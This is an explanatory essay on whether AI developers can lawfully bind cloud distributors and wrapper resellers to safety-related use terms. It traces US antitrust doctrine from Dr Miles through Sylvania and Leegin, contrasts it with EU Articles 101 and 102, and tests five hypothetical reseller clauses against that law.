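# Can AI developers bind resellers to safety terms? Competition law from Dr Miles to Leegin and in the EU

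## How do AI models reach customers through resellers, and what terms go with them?

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, limits what firms may agree about how they sell. One branch covers the conditions a supplier sets when it sells through other firms, such as requiring dealers to charge a minimum price or refuse certain buyers. In *Dr Miles* (1911), the US Supreme Court held agreements on minimum resale prices unlawful, and for most of a century courts condemned them without examining their effects. The Court overruled *Dr Miles* in *Leegin* (2007), but EU law remains much stricter on minimum resale prices.

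AI developers, the companies that train AI models and sell or license access to them, often reach customers through other firms. They want those firms to keep the models away from people who would use them to write malware or design weapons, so they now attach use terms, which are contract terms that limit what buyers do with a product but do not set its price. Judges developed much of the law on resellers with prices and sales territories in mind, so it is not obvious how they would treat a safety rule that a supplier imposes further down the supply chain.

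A reseller is any firm that passes a developer's model on to its own customers. Some resellers are cloud distributors, which offer other companies' models on their cloud platforms. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does this through a service named Bedrock, and Google Cloud through Vertex AI. Others sell wrappers, products that a firm builds on a developer's API and sells under its own name. (An API, or application programming interface, is a connection through which one program sends requests to another.)

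### One request, from the customer to the model

Suppose an insurance company buys a program that summarizes claims files. A small software firm built the program on Claude, Anthropic's model family, and reaches Claude through Bedrock. When a clerk types a question, the program adds its own instructions and sends both to Bedrock under the software firm's AWS account. AWS runs Claude on machines it manages and returns the answer to the program, which displays it to the clerk.

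The insurer has a contract with the software firm and usually with no one else in this chain. The software firm has contracts with both AWS and Anthropic, even if it has never communicated with Anthropic directly. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, a page that lists the terms for each model, names Anthropic as the seller of Claude, and a customer accepts Anthropic's commercial terms by using the model. AWS itself sells the Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba trains, and adds Alibaba's license terms to the sale. AWS therefore resells Qwen but acts more like a marketplace for Claude.

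Pricing follows the same split. The software firm sets the price the insurer pays. The fees section of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* covers only what the business customer owes Anthropic. AWS (2026) bills customers for Claude on Bedrock but does not seem to set the price. An undated version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* has customers pay the cloud provider "at Anthropic's then-current rates" unless the parties agree otherwise.

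Misuse is easiest to see close to the user. The software firm knows its customers by name and handles every prompt, while Anthropic, at the far end of the chain, may see very little. Anthropic explains in the same terms that its technology gives it no access to customer content on the cloud platforms. AWS reserves the right to give a developer information about a customer's use of the developer's model, excluding the customer's content. For Claude on Google's Vertex AI, Anthropic (2024) gave the volume of a customer's usage as an example of what it received. A developer could notice a sudden surge from volume alone, but could not tell requests for malware from requests for marketing copy.

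Anthropic tried to close this gap in 2026, and customers objected. InfoQ (2026) reported that in June, customers using Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock had to share content with Anthropic, which could have people review whatever its systems flagged. The cloud security researcher Chris Farris argued that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutral position between companies and model providers, and that without it customers were just buying from Anthropic "with fewer features". AWS no longer shares the content. Instead, AWS's *Data retention* requires customers who want Fable 5 or its successors 5.1 and 5.2 to let AWS keep their prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and AWS may review them itself. AWS says it does this because the developer makes human review a condition of access. So a developer already requires a cloud distributor to monitor the use of its model, and the distributor makes customers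 accept that monitoring as a condition of service.

Customers who prefer to deal with Anthropic can still pay through AWS by using Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service where Anthropic processes the content outside AWS.

| Route | Seller | Who sends the bill | Who can see content, besides the wrapper's maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude directly from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
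| Claude on Bedrock | Anthropic | AWS | AWS, in limited cases |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS, through its marketplace | Anthropic |
| Qwen on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS, in limited cases |

### How developers write use terms and pass them on

The core of the system is a list of banned uses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits everyone from using Claude to design weapons, break into computer systems without the owner's permission or produce sexual material about children, among other things. A second part sets conditions on risky but legitimate work. If a company uses Claude to screen job applicants or recommend a medical treatment, a qualified person must review the recommendation, and the company must tell the applicant or patient that AI played a part. Anthropic applies the policy to people who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorized resellers, and also to the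 end users of other firms' products. The policy is therefore meant to cover the insurer's clerk, but that doesn't settle whether the clerk or the insurer is contractually bound by it.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, have a similar core and a more open system of exceptions. OpenAI may approve an otherwise forbidden use for a specific partner, on conditions that it can put in writing. A company needs prior review and approval to give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, but not to build the models into an application. Anthropic's commercial terms similarly let customers power their own products with Claude but forbid resale without Anthropic's approval. The distinction makes sense for safety, because a program that only summarizes claims files allows little of the misuse that is possible with direct access.

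Developers most often extend their rules to people they don't deal with directly by holding their own customers responsible for them. OpenAI's services agreement makes the customer responsible for end users who come in through the customer's application, and the customer promises not to "permit End Users" to break OpenAI's policies. Carahsoft, a reseller to US government bodies, carries OpenAI's agreement with the same promise. xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, disclaimed any direct contract with end users in its business terms and made its customer responsible for each of them. Anthropic requires the customer to defend the case and pay any judgment if a third party sues Anthropic because of a user's breach of the usage policy.

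A flow-down clause goes further by obliging the reseller to impose the developer's terms on its own customers. In its 2024 terms for Vertex AI, Anthropic asked only for "reasonable efforts" to ensure that customers and other end users complied. Its current commercial terms instead state that the customer and its users may use the service only in compliance with the policy.

Firms in the middle often meet these duties by linking to other companies' terms. The *Additional AI Terms* (2026) of Hyland, a software company that uses Bedrock, consist of little more than two links, one to AWS's service terms and one to its page of model terms. A Hyland customer who wants to know what Anthropic forbids has to go from Hyland's page to AWS's, find the Anthropic contract there and follow its reference to the usage policy. ServiceNow, which sells workplace software, binds customers of certain AI products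 to Google's generative AI policy, its cloud use policy and any other terms that Google may identify as applicable to its Gemini products. Google can therefore add terms after the customer has signed.

Cloud distributors add their own rules. AWS (2025) forbids customers to use AI services, including third-party models, for deliberate deception or unlawful tracking, or to let others do so. Its customer agreement makes each customer responsible for everything that happens under its account, whether or not the customer authorized it. The maker of our claims program must therefore follow both AWS's and Anthropic's rules, which overlap but differ.

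Developers enforce their terms mostly by restricting access. Anthropic may warn a customer, or slow, suspend or end its service. Its commercial terms allow suspension if it reasonably believes that any one user is breaking the rules, so a wrapper could lose its whole supply because of a single customer. Anthropic accepts no liability for the resulting losses. OpenAI also warns that customers may lose access, but allows them to appeal. On Bedrock, the cloud distributor, AWS, handles some of the enforcement. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may use automated systems to look for breaches of its own terms or a developer's, then email the customer with questions. It may suspend customers who break the terms or fail to answer.

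Anthropic's customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the service, and AWS's customers have a comparable duty to supply materials. These standard terms do not provide audit rights in the strict sense, which would let inspectors go through a reseller's records. Identity checks are light for initial access and heavier for some later uses. In October 2025, AWS opened most models on Bedrock to all commercial customers without any manual step, but users of Anthropic's models still had to submit a one-time usage form, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025). Security researchers and life scientists who find Anthropic's technical safeguards too restrictive can apply for adjusted ones through verification programs.

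Some terms restrict access based on who the customer is, regardless of use. Anthropic complained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that firms from countries it does not serve, including China, kept getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Its current policy forbids customers from providing access in breach of its regional limits or to anyone it has banned. Anthropic and OpenAI also forbid customers from using their services to train competing models, a restriction much less obviously linked to safety.

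Developers do not all ban the same things. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI published in November 2025. They listed every clause of Anthropic's terms, the longest set, then added any clauses that appeared only in the other four. Of the 15 broad categories in their summary, Anthropic covered all 15, OpenAI 13, Google 10, DeepSeek 8 and xAI 7. All five companies banned illegal activity, incitement to violence or hatred, harm to children and abuse of the platform itself. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had a category for weapons, and only Anthropic had one for attacks on critical infrastructure.

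The categories behind these counts came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own headings, which favors those two. An empty cell doesn't mean a developer allows the activity, since building a chemical weapon breaks a ban on illegal activity even if the terms don't mention weapons. Google's rules were spread over several documents, and the researchers found it hard to tell which applied. The comparison also dealt with users and researchers, so it left out clauses written for resellers. Still, the lists differ enough that a buyer who finds one developer's too strict may find another's more lenient. Davidson and colleagues also warn against assuming that a written ban is effective. Users of Grok generated sexualized images of children around the turn of 2026, although xAI's terms forbade it.

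### The vocabulary of competition law

A vertical agreement joins firms at different levels of a supply chain, such as a developer and a reseller. A limit it places on one of them is a vertical restraint. A horizontal agreement joins competitors at the same level, such as two developers. Competition law treats horizontal agreements more harshly because rivals who agree on something have usually stopped competing over it, while a supplier and its reseller need each other to make sales. These categories overlap in the AI industry. Google trains Gemini and distributes Claude, and AWS trains its Nova models and distributes nearly every other developer's, so a developer's contract with one of its largest distributors is often also a contract between competitors.

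Economists and courts also distinguish intrabrand from interbrand competition. Intrabrand competition is between sellers of one supplier's product, such as two wrappers that run on Claude and compete for the same insurer's business. Interbrand competition is between suppliers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A vertical restraint often weakens intrabrand competition, and its defenders usually argue that it strengthens interbrand competition. If Anthropic made every wrapper screen its users, the wrappers could no longer undercut one another by skipping the screening, but Claude might gain against other models among buyers who value a careful supplier. American courts care mainly about interbrand competition. EU law gives more weight to intrabrand competition in its own right, partly because the EU was founded to open national markets to traders from other member states.

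US courts judge whether an agreement unlawfully restricts competition by one of two methods. Under the per se rule, some agreements are unlawful whatever their effects or reasons, the standard example being price-fixing between competitors, so a plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement exists. Under the rule of reason, which governs most other agreements, a court asks whether the agreement harms competition on balance in its market. The plaintiff first has to show substantial harm to competition. The defendant may then offer a justification, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. The choice of method often decides the case, because a plaintiff needs far more evidence under the rule of reason, much of it from economists.

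Courts use both methods to apply section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, passed in 1890. Its text outlaws every contract "in restraint of trade", which would cover almost any contract, so the Supreme Court has long limited it to unreasonable restraints. Section 1 applies only to agreements between independent parties. Section 2 covers firms acting alone and forbids them to monopolize a market or attempt to do so. A company may still grow large by selling a better product; the plaintiff must show monopoly power, or a dangerous probability of it, and conduct that shuts rivals out. Private plaintiffs who win under either section recover three times their losses, so a reseller that loses its access has a strong incentive to sue.

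The European counterparts are Articles 101 and 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101 forbids agreements that may affect trade between member states and that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Such agreements are void unless they improve production, distribution or technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain only the restrictions needed to achieve that benefit, and leave substantial competition in place. The European Commission has also issued block exemptions, which are regulations that clear whole classes of agreements in advance. Article 102 forbids the abuse of a dominant position. Dominance itself is lawful, and a company can be dominant with a smaller market share than American courts usually require for monopoly power. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for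 breaching either article.

### Five sample clauses

A hypothetical developer, Tarnwick AI, sells access to its model directly and through resellers. It offers every reseller, from the largest cloud distributor to the smallest wrapper, a contract with these five clauses.

1. *Minimum price.* The Reseller shall not sell access to the Model for less than the price in Schedule A.
2. *Banned uses.* The Reseller shall not use the Model, or let anyone else use it, for a purpose listed in Schedule B. The Reseller shall include the same bans in every contract under which it supplies access, and shall require its customers to do likewise.
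3. *Identity checks and monitoring.* The Reseller shall verify the identity of each customer before giving access, monitor use for breaches of Schedule B, report serious breaches to Tarnwick within 72 hours, and suspend a customer's access when Tarnwick reasonably asks it to.
4. *Listed customers.* The Reseller shall not supply access to a customer in a group listed in Schedule C without Tarnwick's written approval.
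5. *Competing models.* The Reseller shall not use the Model or its outputs to build or train a model or product that competes with Tarnwick's, and shall not help others to do so.

Schedule B bans work on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, attacks on computer systems without the owner's permission, and sexual material about children. Schedule C lists military and intelligence agencies, companies whose owners are in countries that Tarnwick does not serve, and makers of surveillance software.

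Clauses 2 to 5 are close to what developers already do, though Tarnwick is stricter in places. Clause 2 is a full flow-down clause, so it extends to customers of customers. Clause 3 gives every reseller a duty that AWS has for only a handful of models, and it will burden a two-person software firm much more than AWS. Clause 4 lets Tarnwick decide on each listed customer and sets no standard for approval, so Tarnwick could refuse a surveillance company for safety reasons or keep a profitable army contract for its own sales staff. A wrapper with no research team gives up very little under clause 5, but a cloud distributor that trains its own models gives up more because it competes with Tarnwick.

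Clause 1 stands out because it sets a price floor, which has no evident safety purpose. Tarnwick might say it protects the margin resellers use to pay for the checks in clause 3. Manufacturers of medicines, clothes and electrical goods have given courts similar explanations for more than a hundred years.

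## What did the courts decide between Dr Miles and Leegin?

American courts have long treated restraints on resale prices separately from other restraints, such as limits on where a dealer may sell and to whom. The price cases run from 1911 to 2007. The non-price cases started later, but courts adopted the rule of reason for them thirty years before they did so for resale prices.

### Dr Miles and the ban on price floors

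The Dr. Miles Medical Company made medicines from secret formulas and sold them through wholesalers and druggists. The U.S. Supreme Court described the company's contracts in *Dr. Miles Medical Company v. John D. Park & Sons Company* (1911). The company said more than 400 wholesalers and 25,000 retailers had signed them. Each retailer promised never to sell below the full price printed on the package, to pay $25 for every breach, and not to supply any dealer the company had not approved. Wholesalers had to report at least twice a month which retailers had received which packages, and serial numbers helped the company trace packages sold outside this system. Tarnwick's clauses 1, 3 and 4 therefore closely resemble terms in a contract form from 1907, although Dr. Miles was trying to prevent discounts rather than dangerous uses.

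The company was worried about department stores, which sold its medicines at cut prices. It alleged that druggists who could not earn a fair profit stopped stocking the medicines or pushed substitutes. John D. Park & Sons, a wholesaler with a store in Cincinnati, refused to sign the company's contract. According to the complaint, Park persuaded dealers who had signed to break their contracts and supply it, then resold the medicines cheaply with the serial numbers removed. The company sued Park for inducing those breaches. Park had promised nothing, so the claim depended on whether the other dealers' promises were valid. The Court assumed the allegations were true but ruled for Park because it held the promises invalid.

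Justice Charles Evans Hughes gave two main reasons. The first was that the common law had long refused to enforce general restraints on resale. He quoted the English jurist Edward Coke, who wrote that if a man hands over a horse on condition that the new owner never sell it, the condition is void because the man has no interest left in the horse. The second was that the contracts resembled a cartel. The extra profit from fixed retail prices went to the dealers, who could not lawfully have agreed among themselves to fix prices, and the company could not fix prices for them through thousands of identical contracts.

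Part of the opinion reaches beyond prices. Hughes understood the company to argue that a manufacturer who is free not to sell may also set conditions on the use or resale price of what it sells. He replied that this freedom did not let a seller impose "every sort of restriction" on buyers. That passage gives opponents of use terms only weak support, because the contracts restricted prices and who could buy the medicine, not what patients did with it, and the Court later read the decision as a rule about minimum resale prices. Hughes also rejected the argument that medicines should be treated differently from other goods because they were supposed to cure people. But the company had defended its system as protection for its sales and reputation, so he did not have to decide how to treat a restriction that protected patients.

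Hughes accepted that the owner of a secret process could license it with limits on territory and price, but Dr. Miles had kept its process and sold only the product. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, dissenting, pointed out that the company could get the result it wanted if it made the retailers its agents and kept title to the medicines until the final sale. Both points matter to a developer that keeps its model and sells only access.

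*Leegin Creative Leather Products, Inc. v. PSKS, Inc.* (2007) describes gaps in the ban on price floors. From 1919, a manufacturer could announce resale prices and refuse to supply retailers who ignored them, as long as there was no agreement on prices. In 1937, Congress let states legalize agreements on minimum prices through "fair trade" laws. Such agreements were lawful in 36 states when Congress withdrew that permission in 1975.

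### Territories and customers: Schwinn and Sylvania

The Court first considered a per se rule for non-price restraints in 1963, in a case about a truck maker's exclusive territories. It declined to adopt one because it knew too little about the effects of such restraints, but it did adopt one in *United States v. Arnold, Schwinn & Co.* (1967).

Schwinn had the largest share of the American bicycle market in 1951, about 22 percent. By 1961 it had 12.8 percent, while a rival that sold mainly to mass merchandisers had 22.8 percent. Schwinn sold through 22 distributors, each with its own territory, and through franchised retailers. It did not allow either group to supply shops outside the franchise. On about three quarters of sales, Schwinn shipped directly to the retailer and paid the distributor a commission. Distributors bought most of the remaining bicycles and resold them.

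The Court made the outcome depend on ownership. Once a distributor or retailer had bought a bicycle, any limit on where or to whom it could resell was unlawful per se. If Schwinn kept the title and the risk, and the dealer acted only as its agent, the rule of reason applied and the Court upheld the limits. A distributor's duty to sell only to franchised shops could therefore be unlawful per se for a bicycle it had bought and lawful for one it held as Schwinn's agent. The government had dropped its argument for a per se rule, so the Court went further than the government asked. Under *Schwinn*, Tarnwick's clause 4 would be unlawful whenever a court found that a reseller had bought what it passed on.

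The rule lasted ten years, until the U.S. Supreme Court overturned it in *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania* (1977), a dispute over television sales. Sylvania's share of national sales had dropped to between 1 and 2 percent, while RCA, the market leader, had as much as 60 to 70 percent. In 1962 Sylvania stopped using wholesalers and began selling directly to a smaller group of franchised retailers. A location clause allowed each of them to sell Sylvania sets only from approved premises. The company hoped to attract more aggressive retailers by giving them fewer Sylvania competitors nearby. By 1965 its share had risen to about 5 percent. The Court thought the strategy had apparently worked, but did not try to separate the effect of the location clause from that of the other changes.

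Continental, one of Sylvania's most successful retailers, fell out with the company when Sylvania approved a new dealer about a mile from a Continental store in San Francisco. Continental canceled a large order and bought from a competitor. It also asked to sell Sylvania sets in Sacramento, and when Sylvania refused, Continental said it was moving stock there anyway. Sylvania ended Continental's franchises. At trial, the judge followed *Schwinn* and told the jury it did not matter whether the location clause was reasonable. The jury awarded $591,505, which the court trebled to about $1.77 million.

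An appeals court reversed, finding that the case differed from *Schwinn*. The Supreme Court agreed with the result but saw no real difference, so it overruled *Schwinn*. The majority found no economic reason for the rule to depend on who owns the goods, since a location clause affects competition in the same way whether the retailer owns the television or holds it as an agent. Such a clause may reduce intrabrand competition but increase interbrand competition, and customers can buy another brand if a Sylvania dealer charges too much. Nobody had shown that non-price restraints usually do serious harm, which a per se rule requires. The Court therefore returned them to the rule of reason but left open the possibility of a per se rule for particular applications.

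Justice Byron White agreed that Sylvania should win but would have kept the Schwinn precedent. He stressed that Sylvania, unlike Schwinn, had not restricted the customers to whom its retailers could sell. The majority answered that Schwinn's customer restriction and Sylvania's location clause had the same purpose and effect on competition. This matters for clause 4 because it means that courts apply the rule of reason to customer restrictions too.

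### Prices: Business Electronics, Khan and Leegin

In *Sylvania*, the Court left price floors under the per se rule. A footnote explained that price floors almost always reduce price competition, including competition between brands, and that they can help competitors run a cartel. It added that Congress had recently endorsed the rule by repealing the fair trade exemption. Resale restrictions on price were now under a strict rule and all others under a lenient one, and a good deal of money could depend on which rule covered a contract.

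The U.S. Supreme Court drew the boundary in *Business Electronics v. Sharp Electronics* (1988). Sharp sold electronic calculators through two Houston retailers, Business Electronics and Gilbert Hartwell, and Business Electronics generally charged less. In June 1973 Hartwell threatened to stop being a Sharp dealer unless Sharp dropped Business Electronics within 30 days, and Sharp did so in July. A jury found that Sharp and Hartwell had agreed to the termination because of Business Electronics' low prices, and it awarded $600,000 before trebling.

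The Court held, by six votes to two, that this was not enough for the per se rule. The plaintiff also had to show an agreement on the price or price level that the remaining dealer would charge, and the trial judge had not asked the jury about that. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that any vertical restraint may allow dealers to charge more, and that restraints that fund better service do so by protecting the dealer's margin. If a likely price increase triggered the per se rule, little would remain of *Sylvania*. *Antitrust Decision Could Hit Purses of Bargain-Hunters*, in the *Los Angeles Times*, quoted Diane Wood, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, as saying that the ruling could make life harder for discounters "at the margin".

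Scalia's reasoning protects Tarnwick's clause 3. A wrapper may raise its prices to pay for identity checks and monitoring, but a duty to check customers is not an agreement on price. The reasoning would also protect Tarnwick if it cut off a low-priced reseller for skipping the checks, even after a more expensive reseller complained. But if Tarnwick and the complaining reseller also agreed on what that reseller would charge, the law on price agreements would apply.

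In *State Oil Co. v. Khan* (1997), the Court ruled that price ceilings are not unlawful per se. Barkat Khan leased a gas station from State Oil and bought its gasoline at 3.25 cents a gallon below a suggested retail price. He could charge less than that price at the expense of his margin, but he had to hand over anything he charged above it, so he had nothing to gain from exceeding it. The Court overruled a 1968 decision about newspaper deliveries that had made such ceilings unlawful per se, since ceilings often keep prices low for consumers and a supplier has little reason to set them so low that its own dealers suffer. As the Congressional Research Service noted in *Vertical Maximum Price Fixing*, ceilings moved to the rule of reason rather than becoming automatically lawful. This left price floors as the last of these restraints under a per se rule.

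The Court abandoned that rule ten years later in *Leegin*. Leegin made leather goods and accessories under the Brighton brand and sold them in more than 5,000 stores, mostly small boutiques. In 1997 it announced that it would stop supplying retailers that sold below its suggested prices. A year later it offered incentives to shops that pledged to follow those prices. Kay's Kloset, a women's clothing store in Lewisville, Texas, joined the program for a time. Brighton was the store's most important brand and had once brought in 40 to 50 percent of its profits.

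In December 2002 Leegin discovered that Kay's Kloset was selling the whole Brighton line at 20 percent off. The store said it was matching nearby competitors. When the store refused to stop, Leegin cut off its supply, and PSKS, which owned the store, sued. The trial judge applied the per se rule and excluded testimony from Leegin's economist that the pricing policy helped competition. The jury awarded $1.2 million, and trebling, fees and costs brought the judgment to $3,975,000.80.

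Leegin did not deny on appeal that it had made price agreements with its retailers. It argued only that the court should have weighed their effects, and five of the nine justices agreed. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion overruled *Dr Miles* and put price floors under the rule of reason, because they can sometimes help a brand compete by rewarding retailers for good service. Kennedy also thought the old rule no longer fit the surrounding law. A manufacturer could already protect its retailers' margins by granting exclusive territories or unilaterally refusing to supply discounters, so the ban mostly pushed manufacturers toward clumsier methods. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission supported the change.

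PSKS also argued that Leegin was part of a horizontal cartel with competing retailers, because Leegin's president had an interest in about 70 stores that sold Brighton. The majority refused to consider this argument because PSKS had not raised it in the lower courts. AI developers often sell directly in competition with their own resellers, so a price floor in a reseller contract could still face a claim that it is really an agreement between competitors.

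### Breyer's dissent

Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters in *Leegin*, acknowledged that the question would be difficult if the Court were facing it for the first time, and said he might then have accepted an exception for new companies entering a market. But the Court had followed a clear rule for nearly a century, and he saw no change in the economy or in economic knowledge that justified dropping it. The arguments for price floors were decades old, and Congress had heard them before it repealed the fair trade exemption in 1975. At that time, the two agencies that now wanted to end the rule had defended it.

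He also thought that people had relied on the rule too heavily for the Court to overrule it. Discount chains had planned their businesses around it, and shopping malls had counted on those chains as tenants. The other precedents that the Court had recently overruled in this field were much younger, and few people had relied on them. The economic changes that Breyer could find supported keeping the rule. For example, the eight largest domestic makers of refrigerators and freezers held 91 percent of the market in 1963 and 95 percent in 2002. Price floors are more dangerous in concentrated markets because they make it easier for manufacturers to notice and discourage one another's price cuts.

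Breyer's other main objection was practical. He accepted that price floors sometimes help consumers, but doubted that judges and juries could tell when. Courts would find it hard to establish whether the manufacturer or its retailers wanted the floor, and arguments over market power require competing experts and a great deal of time. Any business can follow a simple rule against agreeing on prices. The majority expected courts to develop simpler tests with experience.

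The rest of the case gives Breyer's practical point some support. When PSKS returned to the lower courts, it had to describe a market in which Leegin's policy harmed competition. In 2010 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, upheld the dismissal of PSKS's complaint because the markets it proposed were not plausible. The store had won almost $4 million under the per se rule but did not get a trial under the rule of reason. The outcome shows that a small plaintiff may never get the chance to prove harm, though it does not prove that Leegin's policy was harmful.

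Breyer also estimated how much the decision could cost consumers. The Department of Justice had compared the states that allowed price floors before 1975 with those that did not, and estimated that the agreements raised prices by 19 to 27 percent. The majority had cited an estimate that such agreements never covered more than 10 percent of consumer purchases, which Breyer calculated was just over $300 billion a year by 2007. An increase of 19 to 27 percent on that amount is $57 billion to $81 billion, or roughly $750 to $1,000 a year for a family of four. This is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it uses the 10 percent maximum and leaves out the value of any better service that customers received. The majority had also cited a range that started at 4 percent, which would reduce the cost to about $300 to $430 per family.

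### Price floors since 2007

*Leegin* changed only federal law. States have their own antitrust statutes, which their courts can interpret differently. New York and other states had asked the Court to keep the per se rule, in a brief posted by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2020). A month after the decision, the American Antitrust Institute (2007), a research and advocacy group, warned the Senate that the ruling would end uniform treatment among the states.

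Some states still prohibit minimum resale prices outright after *Leegin*, though fewer have a firm rule than is sometimes assumed. Maryland has the clearest rule. In 2009 its legislature declared that a contract setting a minimum price for a retailer, wholesaler or distributor is an unreasonable restraint of trade. The statute covers services as well as goods, so a developer could not escape it by arguing that API access is a service. California's supreme court held vertical price-fixing unlawful per se in *Mailand v. Burckle* (1978). The U.S. Supreme Court had no power to overrule that decision because it concerned state law, and California's attorney general continued to bring cases against price floors after 2007.

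Other states' rules are weaker or have changed. New York law makes a minimum resale price for a commodity unenforceable, but a state appeals court held in 2012, in a case against the mattress maker Tempur-Pedic, that the law does not make the agreement illegal. The same year, in a suit against Leegin itself, the Kansas Supreme Court held that price floors were still unlawful per se under Kansas law, but the state legislature replaced that rule with a reasonableness test in 2013. David Olson, in *Resale Price Maintenance & State Law Holdups*, treats strict state rules as an obstacle to a practice that manufacturers often have good reasons to use. For Tarnwick, these rules make one nationwide price in Schedule A a bad idea, even if it would survive in federal court.

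The split also gave economists a way to test Breyer's prediction that prices would rise. Alexander MacKay and David Aron Smith, then doctoral students at the University of Chicago, published the most prominent attempt in April 2013. Truth on the Market's *Why the New Evidence on Minimum RPM Doesn't Justify a Per Se or Quick Look Approach* (2013), a critique of their paper, calls it an attempted "natural experiment". MacKay and Smith compared changes in prices and output after the ruling between states that kept the per se rule and states whose courts would probably adopt the rule of reason. A recession or a rise in material costs that affected both groups equally would not create a difference between them, so any difference may come from the law.

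MacKay and Smith found higher prices and lower output of household consumer goods in the states that followed the federal change, according to Competition Policy International's *Why the New Evidence on Minimum Resale Price Maintenance Does Not Justify a Per Se or 'Quick Look' Approach*, a critique that makes the same argument. The drop in output is stronger evidence against minimum resale prices than the higher prices are. Higher prices alone fit either side's theory, because customers may be paying for better service that they want. If the service were worth its price, sales should hold steady or rise.

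The study compares legal regimes rather than products with and without a price floor. It also depends on a guess about how courts in many states would rule, and a national manufacturer may use one pricing policy everywhere, which would blur the difference between the two groups. The critics believe that price floors increase output more often than not and should be presumed lawful, though they concede that the data on actual effects are "admittedly sparse". On balance, the study supports Breyer on the direction of the effect, but it is too indirect to show that price floors almost always do harm, as a per se rule would require.

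### Why Sylvania matters more than Leegin for use terms

In Leegin (2007), the Court abandoned its best-known rule against resale restraints. That rule had not applied to use terms for at least thirty years, so the decision did not directly make those terms safer.

| Restraint on a reseller | Unlawful per se under federal law | Rule of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum resale price | 1911 to 2007, apart from the fair trade laws of 1937 to 1975 | Since 2007 |
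| Maximum resale price | 1968 to 1997 | Since 1997 |
| Limits on where or to whom it may resell goods it has bought | 1967 to 1977 | Before 1967 and since 1977 |

The direct authority for Tarnwick's clauses 2 to 4 is therefore *Sylvania*. If Congress or a future Court brought back the per se rule for price floors, those clauses would stay under the rule of reason. Maryland's statute does not cover them either, since it is about minimum prices. A lawyer who defends a use term by citing *Leegin* alone is relying on a more controversial precedent than necessary, because *Leegin* was decided by a single vote and some states have rejected it.

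The Court, however, was deciding where a retailer could sell televisions, not what a customer could do with one. To apply the precedent to a use term, a court has to rely on the decision's broader reasoning, which covers non-price vertical restraints in general. That step seems small. A location clause directly reduces the number of sellers competing for the same customers. Under clause 2, two wrappers can still compete for the same insurance company on price, quality and service, as long as neither helps it attack someone's computers. If the more restrictive clause is judged under the rule of reason, the less restrictive one should be too.

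The argument is weaker for clause 5, the ban on building competing models. Sylvania left its retailers free to sell other brands, and the Court tolerated the loss of competition between Sylvania dealers because competition from other brands would still constrain them. Clause 5 limits competition from other brands. The rule of reason is still the likely starting point, because the clause is a non-price term in a vertical contract, but the existence of rivals would not be enough to defend it if the clause helps Tarnwick keep new ones from appearing.

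Clause 1 may also make the clauses around it easier to challenge. In its case against Schwinn, the government first argued that the limits on territories and customers were unlawful per se because they were part of a scheme to fix retail prices. Continental made a similar claim against Sylvania. Both claims failed on the facts, the government's for lack of proof and Continental's before the jury. Tarnwick's opponents would have better facts, because its price floor is in the same contract as its customer list and monitoring duties. In a state that still condemns price floors outright, a reseller could argue that the checks in clause 3 exist to catch discounters. Deleting clause 1 would remove that argument.

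## Does the law on resale restraints apply to API access at all?

The cases so far were about physical goods. Tarnwick sells access to a model that stays on a server, so it might argue that this law does not apply to it. It could claim that its usage policy is its own decision and not an agreement, that the firms passing on access to its model are its agents, or that nobody resells anything.

### Is a usage policy an agreement?

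A violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and the American rule on what counts as acting alone comes from *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919). Colgate made soap and toiletries. According to the indictment, it sent dealers lists of uniform resale prices, warned that it would not supply anyone who charged less, and asked for information about discounters. It asked discounters to promise to keep to its prices, supplied those who promised, and refused to supply the rest.

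Those promises look like agreements, and the government argued that they were. But the Supreme Court had to accept the trial judge's reading of the indictment. Despite "some serious doubts", it concluded that the judge had read the indictment as not alleging an agreement on resale prices. On that reading, Colgate had only chosen its customers. The Court held that a manufacturer with no purpose of creating or maintaining a monopoly may deal with whomever it likes, and may announce in advance when it will refuse to sell. It distinguished *Dr Miles* as a case about contracts.

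*Colgate* protects less than its facts suggest. In *United States v. A. Schrader's Son* (1920), the U.S. Supreme Court said that *Colgate* had rested on an uncertain reading of a vague indictment. In 1922 the Court let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stop the food company Beech-Nut from enforcing its resale prices through "cooperative means", such as having dealers report discounters. In 1960 it ruled against the drug maker Parke, Davis, which had enlisted wholesalers to cut off retailers that undercut its prices. A developer that asks a cloud distributor to cut off a wrapper also relies on another firm's help, so it cannot assume that a court would treat the cut-off as the developer's decision alone.

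In *Monsanto Co. v. Spray-Rite Service Corp.* (1984), the Court explained what a plaintiff must prove when a supplier claims to have acted alone. Spray-Rite sold weedkillers at a discount and was the tenth largest of about 100 distributors of Monsanto's main corn herbicide. In October 1968, Monsanto declined to renew Spray-Rite's contract. Spray-Rite alleged that Monsanto had conspired with other distributors, who had complained about Spray-Rite's prices. Monsanto said it had declined because Spray-Rite failed to hire trained salesmen. A jury awarded Spray-Rite $3.5 million, which the trial court trebled.

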